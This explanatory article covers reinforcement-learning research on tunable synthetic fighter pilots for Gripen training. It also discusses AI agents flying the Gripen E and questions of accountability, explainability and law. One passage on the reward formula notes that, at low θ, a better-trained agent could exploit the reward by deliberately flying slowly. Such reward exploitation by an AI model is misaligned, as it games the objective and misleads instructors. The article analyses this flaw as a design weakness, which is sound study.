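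The remaining term, r_tgt, is the distance to the target one step ago minus the distance now. It is a form of reward shaping, an extra reward that guides an agent before it has discovered how to reach its goal. Källström and Heintz set the discount factor to 1 here, so later rewards count in full and the intermediate distances cancel. For a strike aircraft that starts 60 km away and finishes at 10 km, the sum is

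(60 − 59.7) + (59.7 − 59.4) + … + (10.3 − 10) = 60 − 10 = 50

The aircraft earns 50 from this term whether it flies straight in or makes a detour, because it must regain any distance it loses on the way. The term therefore reduces the reward for failure without favouring one successful route over another, so the choice of route depends on time and safety.

With a discount factor below 1, the distances would no longer cancel. Shaping would then need a corrected formula to leave the best policy unchanged, and Källström and Heintz point out that it can have odd effects far from the goal. With a factor of 0.95, an aircraft that drifts from 60 to 60.3 km away would receive a reward of 60 − 0.95 × 60.3, or about +2.7, even though it moved the wrong way. It would receive slightly more for moving closer, but the signal is confusing.

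### What happened when θ changed

Källström and Heintz drew θ between 0.2 and 0.8 before each of the 50,000 training episodes, then tested three settings in 1,000 simulations. They trained one set of teams with MADDPG and another with single-agent DDPG for comparison. The scores are means with standard deviations, and a higher (less negative) mean is better.

| Algorithm and score | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
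|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, Safety | −358.1 ± 271.3 | −399.5 ± 272.5 | −485.1 ± 311.6 |
| MADDPG, Time | −396.4 ± 76.8 | −349.6 ± 57.4 | −339.0 ± 55.9 |
| DDPG, Safety | −507.2 ± 348.6 | −525.1 ± 342.3 | −561.6 ± 372.3 |
| DDPG, Time | −346.6 ± 68.5 | −338.0 ± 62.8 | −337.7 ± 64.7 |

As θ rose, the MADDPG teams flew faster and kept formation less well, as intended. One aircraft can lose at most 300 points for time in a 300-second episode, so the time scores must be totals for both aircraft. On that reading, the average flight took about 198 seconds at θ = 0.2, 175 at 0.5 and 170 at 0.8.

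Most of the time saving came in the first half of the range. Moving θ from 0.5 to 0.8 saved about five seconds per flight but lowered Safety by twice as much as moving from 0.2 to 0.5. When scored with the weights for θ = 0.8 and without r_tgt, the flights at θ = 0.5 did slightly better than those at θ = 0.8 (−360 against −368). The gap is small, and r_tgt might account for it, but it suggests that the team had not quite learned the best behaviour for the daring end of the range.

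In an example episode from Källström and Heintz, the cautious pair lined up before entering the air defence system's range and finished in 179 seconds. The daring pair entered before it had lined up properly and finished in 141 seconds.

The standard deviations are large, and for Safety they are more than twice the difference between the extreme settings. Much of this variation presumably comes from the random starting positions, since a pair that starts far apart loses many points before it can form up. The paper does not separate the effect of starting positions from differences between trained teams, so it doesn't show how reliably any one team responds to θ.

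Changing θ also had a larger effect with MADDPG. Across the range of θ, Safety changed by 127 points with MADDPG and 54 with DDPG, while Time changed by 57 and 9. When both scores are combined using their weights, MADDPG led by about 109 points at θ = 0.2 but only 14 at θ = 0.8. This makes sense because two aircraft in a hurry can do well by simply flying to the target, while a formation depends on what both of them do. MADDPG teams also learned faster, levelling off after about 10,000 episodes, while DDPG teams needed more than 40,000 to get close.

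### What "Safety" measures

The Safety score measures formation and alignment, not hits or losses, and an episode ended only when the strike aircraft arrived or time ran out. A kilometre of formation error also lowers the score by the same amount far from the target as it does within range of the air defence system, where it matters. The experiment therefore shows that θ controls how carefully the pair lines up, but it did not measure how many more aircraft would survive.

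The scores also roughly indicate how well the pair kept formation. Dividing Safety by Time gives an average of −0.90 per second at θ = 0.2 and −1.43 at θ = 0.8. Given the possible range of the alignment reward, the escort was on average 4.5 to 7 km from its proper place at the cautious setting and 7 to 10 km at the daring one. Neither distance suggests a tight formation, though both averages include the time the pair took to form up.

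The formula has another weakness at low values of θ. Apart from r_tgt, a pair in perfect formation and alignment earns 0.5(1 − θ) − θ per second, which is positive when θ is below one third. At θ = 0.2, such a pair gains 0.2 points for every second it delays its arrival, so the best policy might be to fly as slowly as possible. The trained teams didn't hold formation and alignment well enough for this to matter much on average. A better-trained team might exploit it, and an instructor would then see an opponent that was slow rather than careful.

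### The limits of a weighted sum

Even a perfectly trained tunable agent could not offer every sensible compromise. Suppose an aircraft can follow three policies, whose values for speed and safety are (0, 10), (4, 4) and (10, 0). With a weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the policies score 10(1 − w), 4 and 10w. One of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no weight selects the middle policy.

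Yet neither extreme beats the middle policy on both objectives. The middle policy belongs to the Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A weighted sum misses the policies where this front bends inwards. In the original example, an instructor turning the dial would see the aircraft jump from one extreme to the other at w = 0.5. If the middle policy were worth (6, 6) instead, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

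Källström and Heintz acknowledged this limit in the gridworld paper. They could not replace the weighted sum with another function, because their method combines the rewards at every time step, and that works only with a linear function. Picking one of several policies at random before each episode is another way to reach more of the possible trade-offs. Alternating between the two extremes gives an average of (5, 5), which looks better than (4, 4), but every flight is either reckless or very slow.

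In the 2022 study for which they surveyed pilots, Källström and colleagues argued that this difference matters to pilots because a pilot wants to survive each mission, not just do well on average over a campaign. They also doubted that a pilot's preferences are linear. Safety may matter infinitely more than anything else until the chance of survival reaches a certain level, and after that the pilot may care about time or fuel. Weights can't express such a threshold, because in a weighted sum a large enough time saving can always offset a little more danger. In the example, a pilot who requires at least 3 on both objectives would accept only the policy worth (4, 4), which the weights can't select.

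### T-Actor and MO-Dreamer

Källström developed these ideas further in his 2023 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Improved Utility of Simulation-Based Training*, which presents two agents. One, the Tunable Actor (T-Actor), is a single network that takes the priorities as input, as in the 2019 work, so an instructor can compare trade-offs and pick one. According to the thesis, tests in gridworlds and in the Gripen simulator showed that it needs fewer training steps. In the gridworld tests, one tunable agent took 20 million steps to cover four settings that took four fixed agents 40 million steps in total.

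The other agent, Multi-Objective Dreamer (MO-Dreamer), is for priorities that change while the agent is still learning. In *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Utility Functions*, Källström and Heintz (2023) built it on DreamerV2, an existing agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. MO-Dreamer starts from a situation it has already met and uses the model to predict the next 15 steps. It can repeat this with priorities it has not yet been given. That would be useful with a slow simulator, because the agent gets more practice from each flight in the simulator.

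They tested MO-Dreamer on two standard problems, neither of them about aircraft. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore, and changing weights set the relative importance of each ore and of fuel. The researchers measured regret, the gap between the best possible result under the current weights and the agent's result. When the weights changed every episode, MO-Dreamer's average regret was 0.066, compared with 0.122 and 0.128 for two agents that learned without a model. When the weights changed only every 1,000 episodes, its regret was 0.061 with practice on imagined priorities and 0.092 without it.

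The results were mixed in Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine must choose between nearby treasures and more valuable ones further away. When the weights changed every episode, MO-Dreamer learned quickly and had the lowest regret over the whole run, at 0.65 compared with 0.77 for the better of its rivals. After the first fifth of the run, however, its regret was 0.46 and that rival's was 0.33. The quality of the final policy may matter more than learning speed for an opponent that pilots will use for years.

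MO-Dreamer still combines its objectives with a weighted sum. Källström and Heintz left non-linear preferences, which they think fighter pilots have, to future work.

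## What questions does the military use of such agents raise?

Källström and Heintz present their work as research on pilot training. In one sentence of their 2019 paper on open-source software, however, they call machine learning highly relevant to military simulation and to "decision-making components in live systems". The phrase covers software on board actual aircraft, but they do not say which decisions they mean. Neither that paper nor the 2022 study for which Källström and colleagues surveyed pilots discusses autonomous weapons.

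In the 2022 study, synthetic pilots would run on board real aircraft, but only as simulated participants in a training exercise. They would control nothing physical, so one that behaved badly would spoil the exercise or, at worst, provoke the trainee into a dangerous manoeuvre. Software that steers the aircraft can crash it, and if it also controls weapons, it can kill people.

### How far the methods carry over

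The learning methods are not specific to pilot training. MADDPG works the same way whether the network will later control a simulated opponent or a drone. Some examples in the 2019 paper would suit either use, such as a list of high-level actions an agent might choose between: "move to target", "inspect target" and "deliver weapon".

Källström and Heintz also used Saab's own simulation software, and Saab wants the technology in its aircraft. Saab's *Master Thesis, 30 HP*, an advertisement for a student project in 2024, describes reinforcement learning as potentially transformative for future fighter jets, either to make decisions or to help a pilot make them. The unit that placed it had about 20 people, whose work ranged from early research to product development. As a manufacturer, Saab also has the advantage of knowing what its own aircraft can detect. Pierron and Lahire note that the performance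 of military radars is usually classified, which limits how realistic open research can be.

The trained agents from 2019 and 2020 would be of little use in a real aircraft. The airstrike experiment left out altitude, the agents received exact positions instead of radar readings, and no opponent learned to counter them. The project rated its own results at a low technology readiness level.

The amount of training was also small by current standards. The longest run in the defence task was 90,000 ten-minute episodes, or 15,000 hours of simulated time, whereas Saab now reports millions of simulated flight hours for its operational agents. The general approach and the engineers' experience with it are therefore the main things that carry over to those agents, rather than the networks.

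### AI agents on the Gripen E

On 28 May 2025 a Gripen E flew for the first time with Centaur, an AI agent from the German defence company Helsing. Saab (2025) reported that the aircraft handed control to Centaur during the first three flights. Centaur manoeuvred in combat beyond visual range, where opposing pilots are too far apart to see each other, and signalled to the Gripen's pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was aboard, ready to take over, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Saab och Helsing genomför testflygning med AI*.

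On the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D and used sensor data to track it. The testers varied the starting distances and speeds, and switched off the data from the command and control system to see how Centaur performed without it. This was a harder test of perception than any that Källström and Heintz's agents faced. The Swedish defence materiel administration, FMV, paid for the whole project.

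Helsing trained Centaur with reinforcement learning. In Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, the company says it gave Centaur decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. Saab's test pilot Marcus Wandt says in the same article that the team went from defining the scenario to the first flight in less than half a year.

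In November 2026 Saab revealed that it had its own agents. Kolibowski (2026), in *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*, reported from the company's press materials that one of them had controlled a Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), Saab had been testing its agents on the Gripen E for around two years, on tasks that included area denial and battle damage assessment. That would mean the tests began in late 2024, but Saab's release of June 2025 described the Centaur flights as the first with AI in a Gripen E. Either the two years are approximate or Saab did not count the earlier tests as AI flights.

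Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programs, told journalists on 30 October that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only constraint was how quickly FMV and the air force could absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". Nilsson was judging his own company's product, and Kolibowski's report doesn't include the number of flights or any results against an opponent.

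Saab trains these agents in what it calls the AI Fighter Pilot Academy. AIN reports that the training combines reinforcement learning with large language models, and that a new computing centre in Linköping has 1,152 Nvidia processors. Saab says it can now simulate a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time it previously took to simulate 1,200. In 2019, Källström and Heintz named the need for thousands of processor cores as one of the main obstacles to reinforcement learning in military simulation.

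Sällström (2026) explains in *Saab har låtit egna AI-agenter flyga Gripen* that the agents are meant to advise pilots or to steer uncrewed aircraft that fly with them. In August, Saab (2026) showed a full-scale model of the A3-001, a concept for such an aircraft, which it envisions for high-risk missions.

Neither Saab's release on Centaur nor Kolibowski's report mentions Källström and Heintz's research. A shared employer and learning method do not establish that Saab's agents were developed from theirs.

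### Who answers for the balance between risk and speed?

With a tunable agent, several people share this decision. Researchers define safety and the range of the priority weight θ, and an instructor chooses a value for each session. This is reasonable in training, because a poor choice wastes a session and the instructor can correct it in the next.

In combat, θ would affect how much danger a crew faced in return for a faster attack. The person who set it might not know how much risk they had accepted, because a θ of 0.2 does not correspond to any particular chance of losing an aircraft. The reward in the airstrike experiment also left out people on the ground, so no value of θ could make the agent more careful about them.

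The 2022 study sketches a system in which the instructor would be even less involved in the choice. A second learning agent would analyse a trainee's past sessions and adjust both the scenario and the synthetic pilots' priorities. Its reward would depend on how the trainee's performance changed. The instructor would then be responsible for priorities that another program had selected.

One argument for the tunable agent is that every synthetic pilot contains such a trade-off, and θ at least makes it visible. A script that turns back 15 km from a missile battery also reflects a choice about risk, which an engineer may have made years earlier without telling anyone. With an explicit θ, an air force can record the setting, restrict its range and name the person allowed to change it. Källström and colleagues also suggest building rules of engagement into the list of available actions, so that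 an agent cannot choose to attack unless certain conditions hold, whatever the value of θ.

These safeguards still require someone to work out the consequences of each setting of θ. Engineers could simulate thousands of missions at each setting and report the losses and flight times. A commander could then choose between outcomes and be held to that choice, provided the simulation was realistic enough for its results to be reliable.

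### Can anyone explain the agent's decisions afterwards?

In 2019, before they surveyed pilots about it, Källström and Heintz named the lack of transparency in neural networks as a problem for debriefings. Even small networks are hard to interpret. Each policy network in the defence task had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which by a rough count means fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, but an instructor could read them all and still not learn why an agent turned left.

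One remedy is to let the agent make decisions that people already have names for, such as which target to pursue rather than which way to turn. A log can then show, for example, that the agent pursued the northern attacker for 40 seconds before switching to the southern one. According to the 2022 study, such decisions should also make the agent's behaviour easier to explain. The instructor can see from the log what the agent was trying to do, but not why it chose one target over another.

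The instructor could use the simulator for that. A trained network can be run on the same situation as often as the instructor likes, whereas a human role-player can't return to the exact moment of a decision. If an opponent fired early, the instructor could replay the moment with the trainee's aircraft 5 km further away, or with a different θ, and see whether the opponent still fired. If only the distance made a difference, that would be useful for the trainee to know.

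Engineers could also keep the critic after training and use it to compare the expected returns of the alternatives. Its estimates would be less reliable if a person took part in the exercise, because every teammate during training was another agent.

Explanations of an agent's past decisions would probably be enough for many debriefings. Human role-players also give incomplete or mistaken reasons for what they did, and instructors still find their accounts useful. An aircraft that flies itself has to meet a higher standard, because an air force needs confidence in how it will behave in situations that nobody has thought to replay, and explanations of past decisions do not provide that.

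### Could pilots learn the wrong habits?

A simulator can make pilots worse at their job if it rewards behaviour that would fail in combat. In the 2022 interviews, pilots said that success in air combat depends on detecting others without being detected, which includes managing one's own radar emissions. But Källström and Heintz's agents in the defence task received the position of every other aircraft at every step. A trainee who switched off the radar to hide from such an opponent would gain nothing, and might learn not to do it.

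Odd behaviour is a risk too. The agents in the human-agent trial turned constantly, and a pilot who practised against them might expect real enemies to waste energy this way. An agent trained only to win could also find tactics that work because of an error in the simulator, and trainees would then prepare for something that cannot happen.

But most exercises would otherwise use scripted opponents, and trainees who exploit a script's weak spots also learn bad habits. A learned opponent with several settings is at least harder to memorise. The 2022 study proposes two ways to make such opponents more suitable: training each agent with a varied population of other agents, and building its behaviour from handcrafted manoeuvres that follow an air force's doctrine. Instructors could also fly against an agent before any trainee does.

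Simulated opponents that do not fly like human pilots may also become more realistic. If air forces deploy agents like those on the Gripen E, some future opponents will fly this way, and trainees will need practice against them.

None of the experiments measured what trainees learned. A direct test would be to have one group of pilots practise against opponents trained by reinforcement learning and another against scripted ones, then have both groups fly against human role-players with realistic sensors. A difference in their results would show how the type of opponent affects pilots' skill, which reward curves and opinion surveys cannot show.

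### The rules in 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is a public body or a private company. The Act therefore does not cover a synthetic pilot in an air force simulator or an agent that flies a fighter. Any duty to document the training, test the full range of θ or explain decisions has to come from national law, the buyer's contract or the air force's own rules.

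The exclusion depends on how the technology is used, so a civilian product would come under the Act. Källström and colleagues suggest that their ideas could also serve civilian flight training, including the automatic evaluation and profiling of trainees. The part that assessed trainees would probably face strict requirements, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in vocational training. A simulated airliner that only added traffic to the scenario probably would not face them.

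Since 2017, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a United Nations expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group had a mandate to work out, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force.

The group's draft text concerns weapon systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A training simulator does not do this, even if its synthetic pilots fire simulated missiles, and neither does a simulated opponent shown on a real aircraft's cockpit display. According to Saab, Centaur left the firing to the pilot in the 2025 flights, but how much control a pilot has in such an arrangement depends on whether they have enough time and information to refuse the agent's advice.

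Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties, including Sweden, to examine whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. A simulator for pilot training is not a weapon, but if an air force used a policy from the simulator to select or attack real targets, the resulting system would need such a review, whatever its developers originally intended.
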